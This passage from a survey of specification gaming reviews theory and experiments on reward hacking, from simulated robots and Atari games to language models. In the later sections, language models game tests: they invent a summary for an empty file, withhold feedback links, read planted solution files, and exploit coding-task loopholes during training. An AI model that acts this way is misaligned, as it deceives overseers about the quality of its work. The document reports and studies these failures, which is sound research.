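| Action 1 or action 3, half the time each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

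Moving from "always action 2" to an even mix of actions 1 and 3 raises the proxy reward from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.5. A policy that takes action 1 with probability m and action 3 otherwise earns m on both measures, so moving to any such policy with m between 0.1 and 0.9 also raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The general proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two such sums rank all policies alike only if one is a shifted and positively scaled copy of the other. Otherwise, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other, and an agent that can take actions with any probabilities can make that change.

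A policy in this example has two free numbers, since its three probabilities must add up to 1. With two actions, it would have only one, and any proxy that ranked the actions correctly would be unhackable. In a one-state problem, a policy therefore needs at least two free numbers for a proxy to rank every action correctly and still be hackable.

### Exceptions for restricted policies

If the agent must always take the same action, only the first three rows of the table remain, and the proxy ranks them correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because those sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

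Even with a finite set of policies, many proxies are hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

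The same reasoning applies to a larger house. If all rooms are equally valuable and the proxy counts at least one, the pair is hackable exactly when the proxy leaves out two or more. As in the omitted-attribute model, the number left out matters more than the total. A proxy that counts 99 of 100 rooms is not hackable by this definition, but one that counts only one of three is.

### Hackable in principle, gamed in practice

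Hackability requires only that a harmful switch exists, and an optimizer may never make that switch. In the three-action example, "always action 1" has both the highest proxy reward and the highest true reward, so an optimizer that finds it does no harm.

The path to the proxy's maximum can also be harmless. Starting from equal probabilities, the steepest uphill direction for the proxy takes 0.27 from the probability of action 2 and 0.37 from that of action 3 for every 0.63 it adds to that of action 1. The true reward rises by 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.27, or about 0.39. Following the steepest direction in these probabilities never lowers the true reward in this problem.

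Other methods can behave differently. A softmax policy, which is a common choice, gives each action an adjustable score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. If it starts with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%, a small step up the proxy's gradient with respect to the scores lowers the true reward very slightly. The policy later converges on action 1, and the true reward recovers. Whether the true reward falls depends on the starting point and the method, and the definition of hackability includes neither.

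Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts any loss, however small, and it is symmetric, so a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is enough to make a pair hackable. For example, a robot that learned to wash dishes could in principle have solved climate change instead, but nobody expects it to find that policy in training.

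The theorem also does little to support the dimensionality explanation. It applies equally to a problem with two free numbers and to any larger finite one, so it can't explain why gaming would be more common in the larger one. It does show that a system's small size alone can't guarantee safety.

### Three states in which the optimum is the worst policy

In the three-action example, full optimization is harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a problem almost as small in which full optimization leads to the worst possible result. This happens because the proxy rewards a means to an end as if it were an end. For example, an assistant may infer that someone who eats vegetables for her health enjoys the taste.

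The problem has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay, or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

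Let ε = 0.01 and M = 20. A full trip takes 102 steps on average (100 in the common state and one in each of the others) and earns 19 points. Suppose the proxy gives +1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal and is correct everywhere else.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Make the full trip repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay there | 1 | −1 |

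The last policy has by far the highest proxy reward and the lowest possible true reward. Even a smaller reward at the instrumental goal would make staying there the best policy under the proxy, as long as it is above about 0.2, although the terminal goal is still worth a hundred times as much per visit. This is because the agent can collect the small reward on every step but has to wait a long time for each large one.

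Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of error by mixing the true reward with each state's value, which is the future reward expected from that state relative to the long-run average. With these numbers, a mixture of about 6% value and 94% true reward is enough to make the worst policy optimal. They prove that in this problem, for any fixed degree of mixing, the worst policy becomes optimal once M is large enough and ε small enough.

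A reward learned from people can contain the same error. In the model that Marklund and colleagues analyse, a person compares pairs of single steps and judges each partly by where it leads. A standard learning method assumes the person is judging only the reward received so far. Even with unlimited data, it learns the value of each state instead of its reward. When ε is 0.01, the worst policy is again optimal under this learned reward if M is greater than about 1.01. The learned evaluator has only three possible inputs, so neither a large input nor a shortage of examples causes the error.

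This is a calculation, not a training run, but there are so few policies to compare that any optimizer that works on this problem should find the harmful one. The result is stronger than hackability because the harmful policy has the best proxy score. Marklund and colleagues prove it only for this problem. They expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the steps that lead to them are easy to repeat, as in the bicycle's circles and the boat's single arrow.

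### Is there a size below which gaming stops?

The table lists the smallest variable counts for these systems and whether anyone observed gaming in them. It leaves out the two-wheeled robots because their spinning was valid.

| System | What describes the situation | What the search adjusts | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brake | 2 numbers per landing, plus a few readings during it | a program of about 100 elements with one output | observed |
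| Food and poison | 1 yes-or-no memory is enough for the exploit | a small neural network | observed |
| Boat Race | 1 number, the position on the track | 1.5 to 14 billion weights | observed |
| Means as ends | 1 of 3 states | probabilities of moving in 2 states | calculated |
| One state, three actions | nothing, since the state never changes | 2 free probabilities | hackable, but harmless at the optimum |

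The aircraft brake and Boat Race refute the threshold claim for state and action dimension. Boat Race also refutes it for objective dimension, since the designers wanted only laps. The experiments are less decisive for search dimension, because Feldt's programs were fairly small but 100 elements isn't tiny, and the Boat Race models were very large. The means-as-ends problem shows gaming with only two adjustable probabilities, though by calculation rather than experiment.

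Each of these small systems has an adequate scalar reward, but the system can still be gamed if its designers write a different one. The hidden reward in Boat Race is a single number, and so is the true reward in the means-as-ends problem. The existence of such rewards would support the threshold claim only if designers of small systems reliably found them, and the designers of the food-and-poison experiment and the bicycle simulation did not do so at first.

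Small systems are easier to repair, however. Ellefsen and colleagues only had to shuffle the objects, and a designer can see the fault in the means-as-ends proxy by comparing three policies. No one can list every possible policy for Humanoid, let alone for a language model. Low dimensionality may help people find and fix exploits even though it doesn't prevent them.

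## Does stronger optimization produce more gaming when the environment stays the same?

If an environment and its reward stay the same, their flaws do too, so any increase in gaming must come from the optimizer. It may try more candidates, train for longer, or learn better from what it has tried. Most studies that vary these factors find more gaming with stronger optimization, but the effect is often small, and some of the experiments also change the number of dimensions.

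### How many tries does an exploit need?

Suppose a search tests N candidates, and each one independently has a probability p of hitting an exploit. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. The table gives the chance of finding an exploit with 300 candidates (one generation of Sims's creatures), 30,000 (one of his longest runs) and 3,000,000. The values of p are invented.

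| Candidates (N) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

The chance that a search finds an exploit depends almost entirely on Np, the number of candidates it tries times the probability that any one of them is an exploit. A search that tries a hundred times as many candidates is about as likely to find an exploit that is a hundred times rarer. So we can't tell from a report of gaming alone whether the search was strong or the simulator was easy to exploit.

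The number of dimensions matters in this model only if it changes p. Suppose a design has d adjustable numbers, each drawn at random, and the exploit requires k specific ones to fall within a particular tenth of their range. Then p is 10^−k, whatever d is. An exploit that depends on four numbers has p = 0.0001 whether the design has 10 numbers or 10,000. Extra numbers raise p if they create new ways to trigger the flaw, and lower it if they can prevent the exploit from working.

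Real optimizers don't draw candidates independently, and this can matter more than N. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Independent draws need a million candidates on average to get both at once. If the first change already raises the score, a search that keeps improvements needs only about 2,000. If it doesn't, the search won't keep it and must still find both changes at once. How much a better optimizer helps therefore depends partly on whether the environment rewards a partial exploit. The search will also discard a complete exploit that doesn't outscore the alternatives.

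### An old algorithm and a new bug

Some exploits need very little search. Feldt's programs overflowed the braking simulator almost at once. A case from the Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, is harder to classify. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained policies to play it with an evolution strategy, a decades-old method much like Mania and colleagues' random search. One policy finished the first level and then made a series of apparently random hops. The cubes started to blink, and the game awarded points until time ran out. The policy scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

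Researchers had already spent several years training more sophisticated algorithms on Q*bert, and nobody knew about the bug. So finding an exploit doesn't require a sophisticated optimizer, and using one may not be enough. But a simple algorithm can still be a strong optimizer. Judged by how far it raised the proxy, the old method was by far the strongest anyone had used on Q*bert, though not on every Atari game. Optimizers also explore differently. An evolution strategy changes the policy's weights and keeps them fixed for a whole episode, while many other algorithms randomize individual actions. Different exploits may be easier to reach with each approach, in which case the optimizers can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

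### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has an exploit that earlier algorithms missed. Winning is so hard that agents usually train on the running score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters, earning points without progressing towards the end of the game.

In another NetHack task, the agent must find a character called the Oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) reports that the agent gets 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise. It includes the task in its tests but notes that agents can solve it by reward hacking. *Motif* (2023) describes the exploit. Its agent made its character hallucinate without going deep into the dungeon. A hallucinating character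 in NetHack sees monsters as other creatures, and when one eventually looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete.

Dharna and colleagues report a 40% success rate for the agent. They speculate that earlier methods, which often failed to reach the Oracle at all, missed the exploit because their search was weaker. This is plausible, since the exploit takes several steps and the environment gives no reward until the last one.

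However, the new agent also had a different reward, which confounds the comparison. It trained on the task's 50 points plus an extra reward derived from a language model's preferences about events in the game. *Motif* reports that an agent with only the extra reward played much as a person would, and that the gaming came from combining the two rewards, which it calls "misalignment by composition". The extra reward may have strengthened the agent's search by helping it explore far enough to find the hallucination, or it may have changed the proxy by directly rewarding the steps towards hallucinating.

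### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with a true reward that the agents never received. Their main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

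| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | too little weight on health | no | no |
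| COVID | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. In the clearest case, the proxy replaced commuting time with average speed. The agent controlled a few cars that needed to join a motorway from a slip road. With smaller networks, the cars merged and slowed the other traffic a little, but with larger ones the agent stopped them on the slip road and they never merged.

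An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway at 20 metres per second and the agent controls two more. If its cars merge and everyone slows to 17, the average speed is 17. If its cars stop, the average is (18 × 20 + 2 × 0)/20 = 18. The second outcome scores higher on the proxy, even though two drivers never reach their destination.

The example also suggests why behaviour can change suddenly. Whether to merge is close to a yes-or-no choice, and a half-merged car serves neither goal. Once a network can reliably hold its cars back, training doesn't favour a compromise between merging and waiting. Pan and colleagues caution that extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning of the drop.

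These sudden changes support the threshold claim less than they seem to, because the network size that separates safe from unsafe behavior depends on the flaw. The acceptable policy that Pan and colleagues chose as a reference for each proxy ranged from a single layer of four units to two layers of 96. The smaller networks behaved acceptably and the larger ones didn't, but the smallest may simply have been unable to carry out the exploit.

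Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate how common gaming is. Some of the five are also debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was financial cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much insulin that their total cost was higher. A patient with good insurance might still consider this better medicine, though one who couldn't afford it would call it a failure.

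In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. The true reward was lower because it also penalized the political damage from restricting people before they could see an emergency. The proxy omitted this attribute, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and the better optimizer did accept more political damage in exchange for a higher proxy reward.

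In Riverraid, by contrast, stronger optimization of a flawed proxy helped. Under the proxy that penalized shooting, larger networks flew better and shot less, and they scored more real points because they survived long enough to pass checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

### Longer training, finer controls and better readings

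Pan and colleagues varied three other things as checks, including the length of training. When they trained agents for longer on Riverraid with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They had found no such fall for this kind of proxy when they varied network size. Longer training doesn't change the network size, readings, controls or reward function, so this result is evidence that stronger optimization alone can produce gaming, although it comes from one game.

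In the traffic simulation, rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to finer rather than coarser steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the COVID simulation, a higher rate of random testing gave the agent more accurate readings. The true reward fell slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy.

Pan and colleagues count all of these as increases in "optimization power". But in the last two experiments, the search got no better at raising the proxy. Finer controls and better readings seem to have changed which of several similarly scoring policies the agent learned. The number of controls and readings stayed the same, so these results don't support dimensionality as the explanation. They suggest that small changes in what an agent can do may shift it to a worse policy even when its score barely changes.

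### Why network size is a poor test

The main experiment has a bigger problem, which is that it doesn't separate search dimension from optimization strength. A larger network has more weights, so its search dimension is higher. It can also usually represent better policies and reach a higher proxy score, so the optimization is stronger. If gaming increases, either could be the reason. Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the "effective search space" of policies open to the agent, which combines the two in one quantity. Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld results have the same problem.

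One way to separate the two is to add weights without adding any policies. If the 17 readings in HalfCheetah's linear policy first pass through a layer of 17 linear units, the policy has 17 × 17 + 17 × 6 = 391 weights instead of 102, but it can still represent only the same policies. If gaming became more common at 391 weights while the proxy scores stayed the same, search dimension would be a likely cause. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because extra linear layers can change how training proceeds.

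Another option is to compare networks at equal proxy scores. A large network and a small one might both reach a proxy score of 100. If their true rewards are also equal at that point, the large network's extra gaming later comes from its ability to go past 100. If the large network's true reward is already lower, something else about its size matters.

### Turning up the pressure on a fixed problem

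In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues avoided the confound by using problems small enough to solve by calculation. Each problem has a finite list of states and actions, and a policy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network. This let them vary how hard they optimized while keeping everything else fixed.

One of their two methods chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best total reward available after that action. The other maximizes the reward plus α times the policy's entropy, which measures how random the policy is. In both, a large α gives nearly random behaviour and an α near zero gives the best policy for the proxy. They define optimization pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. The two methods gave similar results.

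A problem with one state and three actions is enough to show the effect. Let the proxy rewards for actions A, B and C be 1, 0.9 and 0, and the true rewards be 0.6, 1 and 0. The proxy is nearly right, but it ranks A slightly above B. The first method then gives these results:

| α | Pressure λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
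| 1 | 0.37 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 88% | 12% | almost 0 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| near 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Early on, the agent mostly learns to avoid C, which is bad by both measures. After that, it can raise the proxy further only by switching from B to A, which lowers the true reward. The last 0.05-point gain in proxy reward comes with a 0.15-point loss in true reward.

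Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The possible policies in the example form a triangle, with a corner for each action and every mixture of actions between them. Each reward rises fastest in a particular direction across the triangle. The agent starts in the middle and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too, because its direction is about 29° away from the proxy's. If the agent follows the steepest path, it reaches the edge between A and B with 53% on A and 47% on B, where the true reward is 0.79. It can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the edge towards A, and the true reward falls.

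With more states, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid in more dimensions. Each point records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the corners are policies with no randomness. The path turns each time it hits a face, and at any turn the true reward may start to fall. Each turn also takes the path further from the proxy's own direction, so the proxy reward rises more slowly and the true reward is more likely to fall. A slight change in the proxy can also move the final policy from one corner to another.

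In their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, trees and random problems with up to 512 states. They paired random true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. This kind of gaming, in which the true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure increases, occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That figure includes drops of any size. It also depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards, so it doesn't carry over to rewards that people design.

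### Does the drop grow with the number of states?

Karwowski and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on the gradient claim. They generated random problems with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions, and looked at how the size of the drop varied with each. A policy in such a problem has (states) × (actions − 1) free numbers, which ranges from 8 to 960. Changing the number of states therefore changes the search dimension, although the number of states is not the same as the number of state variables.

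The number of states had no significant effect on the size of the drop (correlation −0.01, p = 0.41), and tests on larger problems gave a similar result. More actions went with slightly smaller drops, with a correlation of −0.06. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of actions surprisingly significant, but it accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. The angle between the proxy and the true reward had a much stronger correlation with the size of the drop, at 0.29.

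This experiment is better evidence than the ones with larger neural networks, because the optimizer solves a large problem about as thoroughly as a small one. The policy got many more free parameters, and the true reward didn't drop further. But random problems lack the walls, tools and physics of designed environments. A designer who writes a reward for a large environment may also make larger mistakes, which the experiment doesn't test because the program drew the proxies at random.

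If stronger optimization causes the drop, stopping early should prevent it. Karwowski and colleagues calculate when to stop, assuming the designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. In the three-action example, the proxy gains 0.78 per unit of distance on the way to the edge and 0.07 along it. With a limit of 29°, the rule stops when the rate falls below 0.37, which happens at the edge. The rule prevented the drop in every run of their experiment, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. It gives up this much because it has to allow for the worst true reward within the angle limit, and the actual one is usually not the worst.

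### Does more reasoning lead to more exploits?

Newer evidence comes from language models, which can work on the same task with more or less effort. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The grading program checks only the format of the answers, so the model can pass by inventing a summary of an article that doesn't exist. In another, a customer-service model can send its feedback link to friendly customers and withhold it from rude ones.

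They compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. For some models, this meant a budget of 2,480 or 16,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning before answering. Overall, all six exploited the settings more often at high effort, but the error bars for low and high effort overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed at least one setting less at high effort. For example, the two Claude models were less likely to log invalid sales at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to.

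The Claude models also don't fit the trend at the low end, since they gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had pointed out that reasoning might help a model find an exploit, or might give it a chance to reconsider one it would otherwise have used. Both may be happening, which would explain why the overall effect is weak.

Further training made more difference than effort did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it trained further, including with reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding. The further-trained version gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Further training doesn't add weights, so a higher search dimension can't explain the rise.

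It is less clear that optimization strength explains this. The models trained on tasks other than these eight, so training wasn't optimizing their scores on the flawed checks. Training may have made them better at finding exploits, or it may have rewarded gaming in flawed coding tasks and so taught them to game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training data and say they can't distinguish these explanations. Some of the untrained models also did too badly on the empty-file task to reach the exploit.

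### Harder tasks and repeated attempts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) kept the models fixed and made the tasks harder. They gave language models text games and access to a simulated file system, where they had planted a file with the solution and a buggy copy of the game's code. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

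This comparison varies the task, not the optimizer, so it isn't evidence that stronger optimization leads to more gaming. A likely explanation is that a harder game makes honest play less rewarding, while reading the solution file takes the same effort as before. Dimension explains little of the effect in two of the games. Wordle got harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the sliding puzzle by starting with more shuffling, which doesn't change the number of tiles. Only Tower of Hanoi got larger, with more disks at harder levels.

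When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. Extra attempts therefore made discovery more likely, as in the simple probability model. But the attempts weren't independent, because a model that had used the file once almost always used it again.

Roth and colleagues also compared twelve models on 21 games and found that ability predicted gaming poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate in games where it didn't hack (58.3%) and Gemma 4 had the lowest (39.6%), but their hack rates were almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.0%. Grok 4.1 Fast had a win rate between theirs but hacked in 28.5% of its three-game sessions. The benchmark counts any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, so some of these hacks may have been only exploration. Even so, if stronger optimizers always gamed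 more, hack rates should have risen more consistently with win rates.

### When does gaming take over during training?

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how quickly a known exploit spreads during training. They trained language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights on coding problems that contained loopholes, in 325 runs with 33 training recipes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts used a loophole.

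Models that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach this point sooner. Some took longer than models that had hardly hacked at all. Even with the same starting model, the timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

Gaming began earlier with more attempts per problem, as the probability model predicts, at least for discovery. If each attempt has a 1% chance of using the loophole, the chance that at least one attempt uses it is 15% with 16 attempts and 47% with 64. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely on later attempts, including those at other problems, so an early discovery can spread.

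Chance also mattered a great deal. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%. They did better with a simulator that tracks only how likely the model is to answer each problem correctly, hack it, or do something else. After they fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%.

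They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. With the same problems and loopholes, the chosen order let the model train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

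## Does changing the simulator change the gaming when the dimensions stay the same?

To test whether exploitable flaws in a simulator cause gaming, an experiment has to change the flaws while keeping the controller, its inputs and the search method the same. The cleanest such experiment used a neural network as the simulator, with one setting that controlled how random it was.

### A learned copy of Doom

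In Take Cover, a scenario in the video game Doom, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for this game without letting it practise in the game itself. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained two networks on the recordings. One network compresses each picture into 64 numbers. The other predicts the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the agent's move and a memory of earlier events, and also predicts whether the agent has just died. Together the two networks form a substitute game with about 6.1 million weights.

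The controller was tiny by comparison, with 1,088 weights, less than a quarter of the number in the default network for cart-pole. It multiplied each of the 64 numbers for the picture and the 1,024 numbers in the predictor's memory by a weight, then moved left, moved right or stayed put depending on the total. An evolution strategy adjusted the weights, testing 64 controllers per generation on 16 runs each.

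In some runs of the early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters in the substitute game from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. This doesn't work in the real game. Survival time was a reasonable score, so the fault was in the simulator.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The predictor had learned from random play, so it was often wrong in situations that random play rarely reached. The controller also had access to the predictor's memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

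### What the temperature changed

The predictor produces a weighted mixture of possibilities for the next picture, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't, and the program picks from the mixture at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the pick is. In the usual formulation, the program raises the probability of each possibility to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It also multiplies the variance within each possibility by τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions as the network learned them.

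Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation across episodes.

| Temperature | In the learned model | In the real game | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
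| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

For comparison, a policy that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, and the best score on the public leaderboard was 820. The numbers of weights, readings, controls and terms in the score were the same at every temperature.

The huge differences at low temperatures are not good evidence of gaming, however. At 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. If the network gives a fireball a 10% chance of forming, a temperature of 0.10 lowers that chance to about 3 in 10 billion. Every controller then survives, so the search has no basis for choosing between them, and the controller it returns plays the real game about as badly as a random one. Much the same probably happened at 0.50, where the 10% chance would fall to 1.2% and the scores are almost identical to those at 0.10.

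The change from 1.00 to 1.15 is more informative. The average score in the model fell by 227 steps, while the average in the real game rose by 224. With 100 test episodes at each setting, the standard error of that rise is about 75 steps, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it. Luck in training might explain it, since the table seems to report a single controller for each temperature. According to the instructions released with the code, *world models experiments* (2018), a supplied controller should average over 900 steps in the real game, with the temperature of the learned game set to 1.25. That is consistent with real scores peaking somewhere near 1.15.

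Randomness makes an exploit harder to use if the exploit depends on a long run of precise movements. Suppose suppressing the fireballs works only if nothing disturbs it for 500 steps. If the chance of a disturbance is 0.1% per step, the exploit works 61% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, it works only 0.7% of the time. Randomness affects ordinary dodging less, because a player can still step out of the way of an unexpected fireball.

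Too much randomness made the substitute game so hard that the agent learned less from it. With randomness set to 1.30, the real score fell 339 steps from its peak, to just above the 750 that counts as solving the task. The controller's results also varied much less between episodes, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpret as a less risky strategy. Average scores in the substitute and real games were closest at 1.30, but the controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game. The simulator that most accurately predicts a controller's real score is therefore not necessarily the best one to train in.

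Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the work, say that the uncertainty added by a higher temperature helps stop the controller from exploiting the model. This is the most natural reading, but they don't report how often controllers extinguished fireballs at each temperature. A higher temperature also makes fireballs less predictable, and training in a harder game could improve performance in the real one even if no controller had ever exploited the model.

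The simulator was equally large at every temperature, so its size can't explain why the real score rose and fell. A defender of the dimensionality explanation could still argue that the simulator had the flaw to begin with because it had millions of weights and learned from pictures. The experiment doesn't test that possibility.

### A smaller copy of the experiment

Cybertronai's informal re-creation of the Doom experiment also varied the randomness. It adds noise of size 0.15 to each prediction. Without the noise, what the controller learns in the learned model no longer carries over to the game. The notes include no scores for this comparison, so it is only weak support.

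The re-creation also cuts off each practice run after 40 steps. The predictor trained on random play that lasted about 22 steps on average, and its errors build up when it runs for 100 steps or more. If each prediction has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, 67% of 40-step runs avoid such errors, but only 37% of 100-step runs do. The limit keeps the controller in situations where the simulator is fairly accurate, while the noise makes the inaccurate situations harder to exploit. Taylor and Massey used a cruder limit when they disqualified creatures that set off too many physics warnings.

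### Noise in a simulator of a real robot

The idea that noise can stop a search from exploiting a simulator's errors is much older. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested it in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot, evolved small neural networks to control the simulated version, and then copied the networks to the real one.

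Jakobi and colleagues evolved networks to control a robot in two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cylinders. In the other, it had to find a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. For each task, they ran the search five times with no noise in the simulator, five times with about as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five times with twice that much. Each run tested 1,000 networks for two trials of 20 simulated seconds. The networks could vary in size, but the genome, which had room for 30 neurons, and the robot's sensors and motors were the same throughout.

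Jakobi and colleagues marked each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The table gives the average marks.

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Finding the lamp: quality | Finding the lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
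| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Networks that evolved with the measured level of noise did best on all four averages. However, the people who designed the experiment gave these marks subjectively, and for only a small number of runs. Individual networks also varied a lot. One that evolved without noise got 8 for its match on the obstacle task, higher than two of the five that evolved with the measured noise.

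In the simulator without noise, one network steered round the arena by making turns of exactly 90 degrees. It was effectively blind on one side, but it scored well because the same situation always produced the same turn. When it controlled the real robot, the turns were never quite exact, so the robot drifted out of its circuit and hit things.

Another network exploited the extra noise. It used two light sensors, one on each side, and the robot moved forwards only if both readings were high enough. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too low. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations regularly pushed both over the threshold, and the robot moved towards the lamp. The real robot mostly jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The match between simulated and real behaviour scored 2 out of 10, the lowest mark in the experiment.

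A rough calculation shows why doubling the noise could matter. Suppose each sensor's reading is below the threshold by two standard deviations of the measured noise, and the two sensors fluctuate independently. With the measured noise, both readings would exceed the threshold together in about 0.05% of updates. The simulator updated ten times a second, so this would happen about once every three minutes. With double the noise, it would happen in about 2.5% of updates, or once every four seconds. A 20-second trial would therefore be long enough for the robot with double noise to make progress, but usually too short for the robot with the measured noise.

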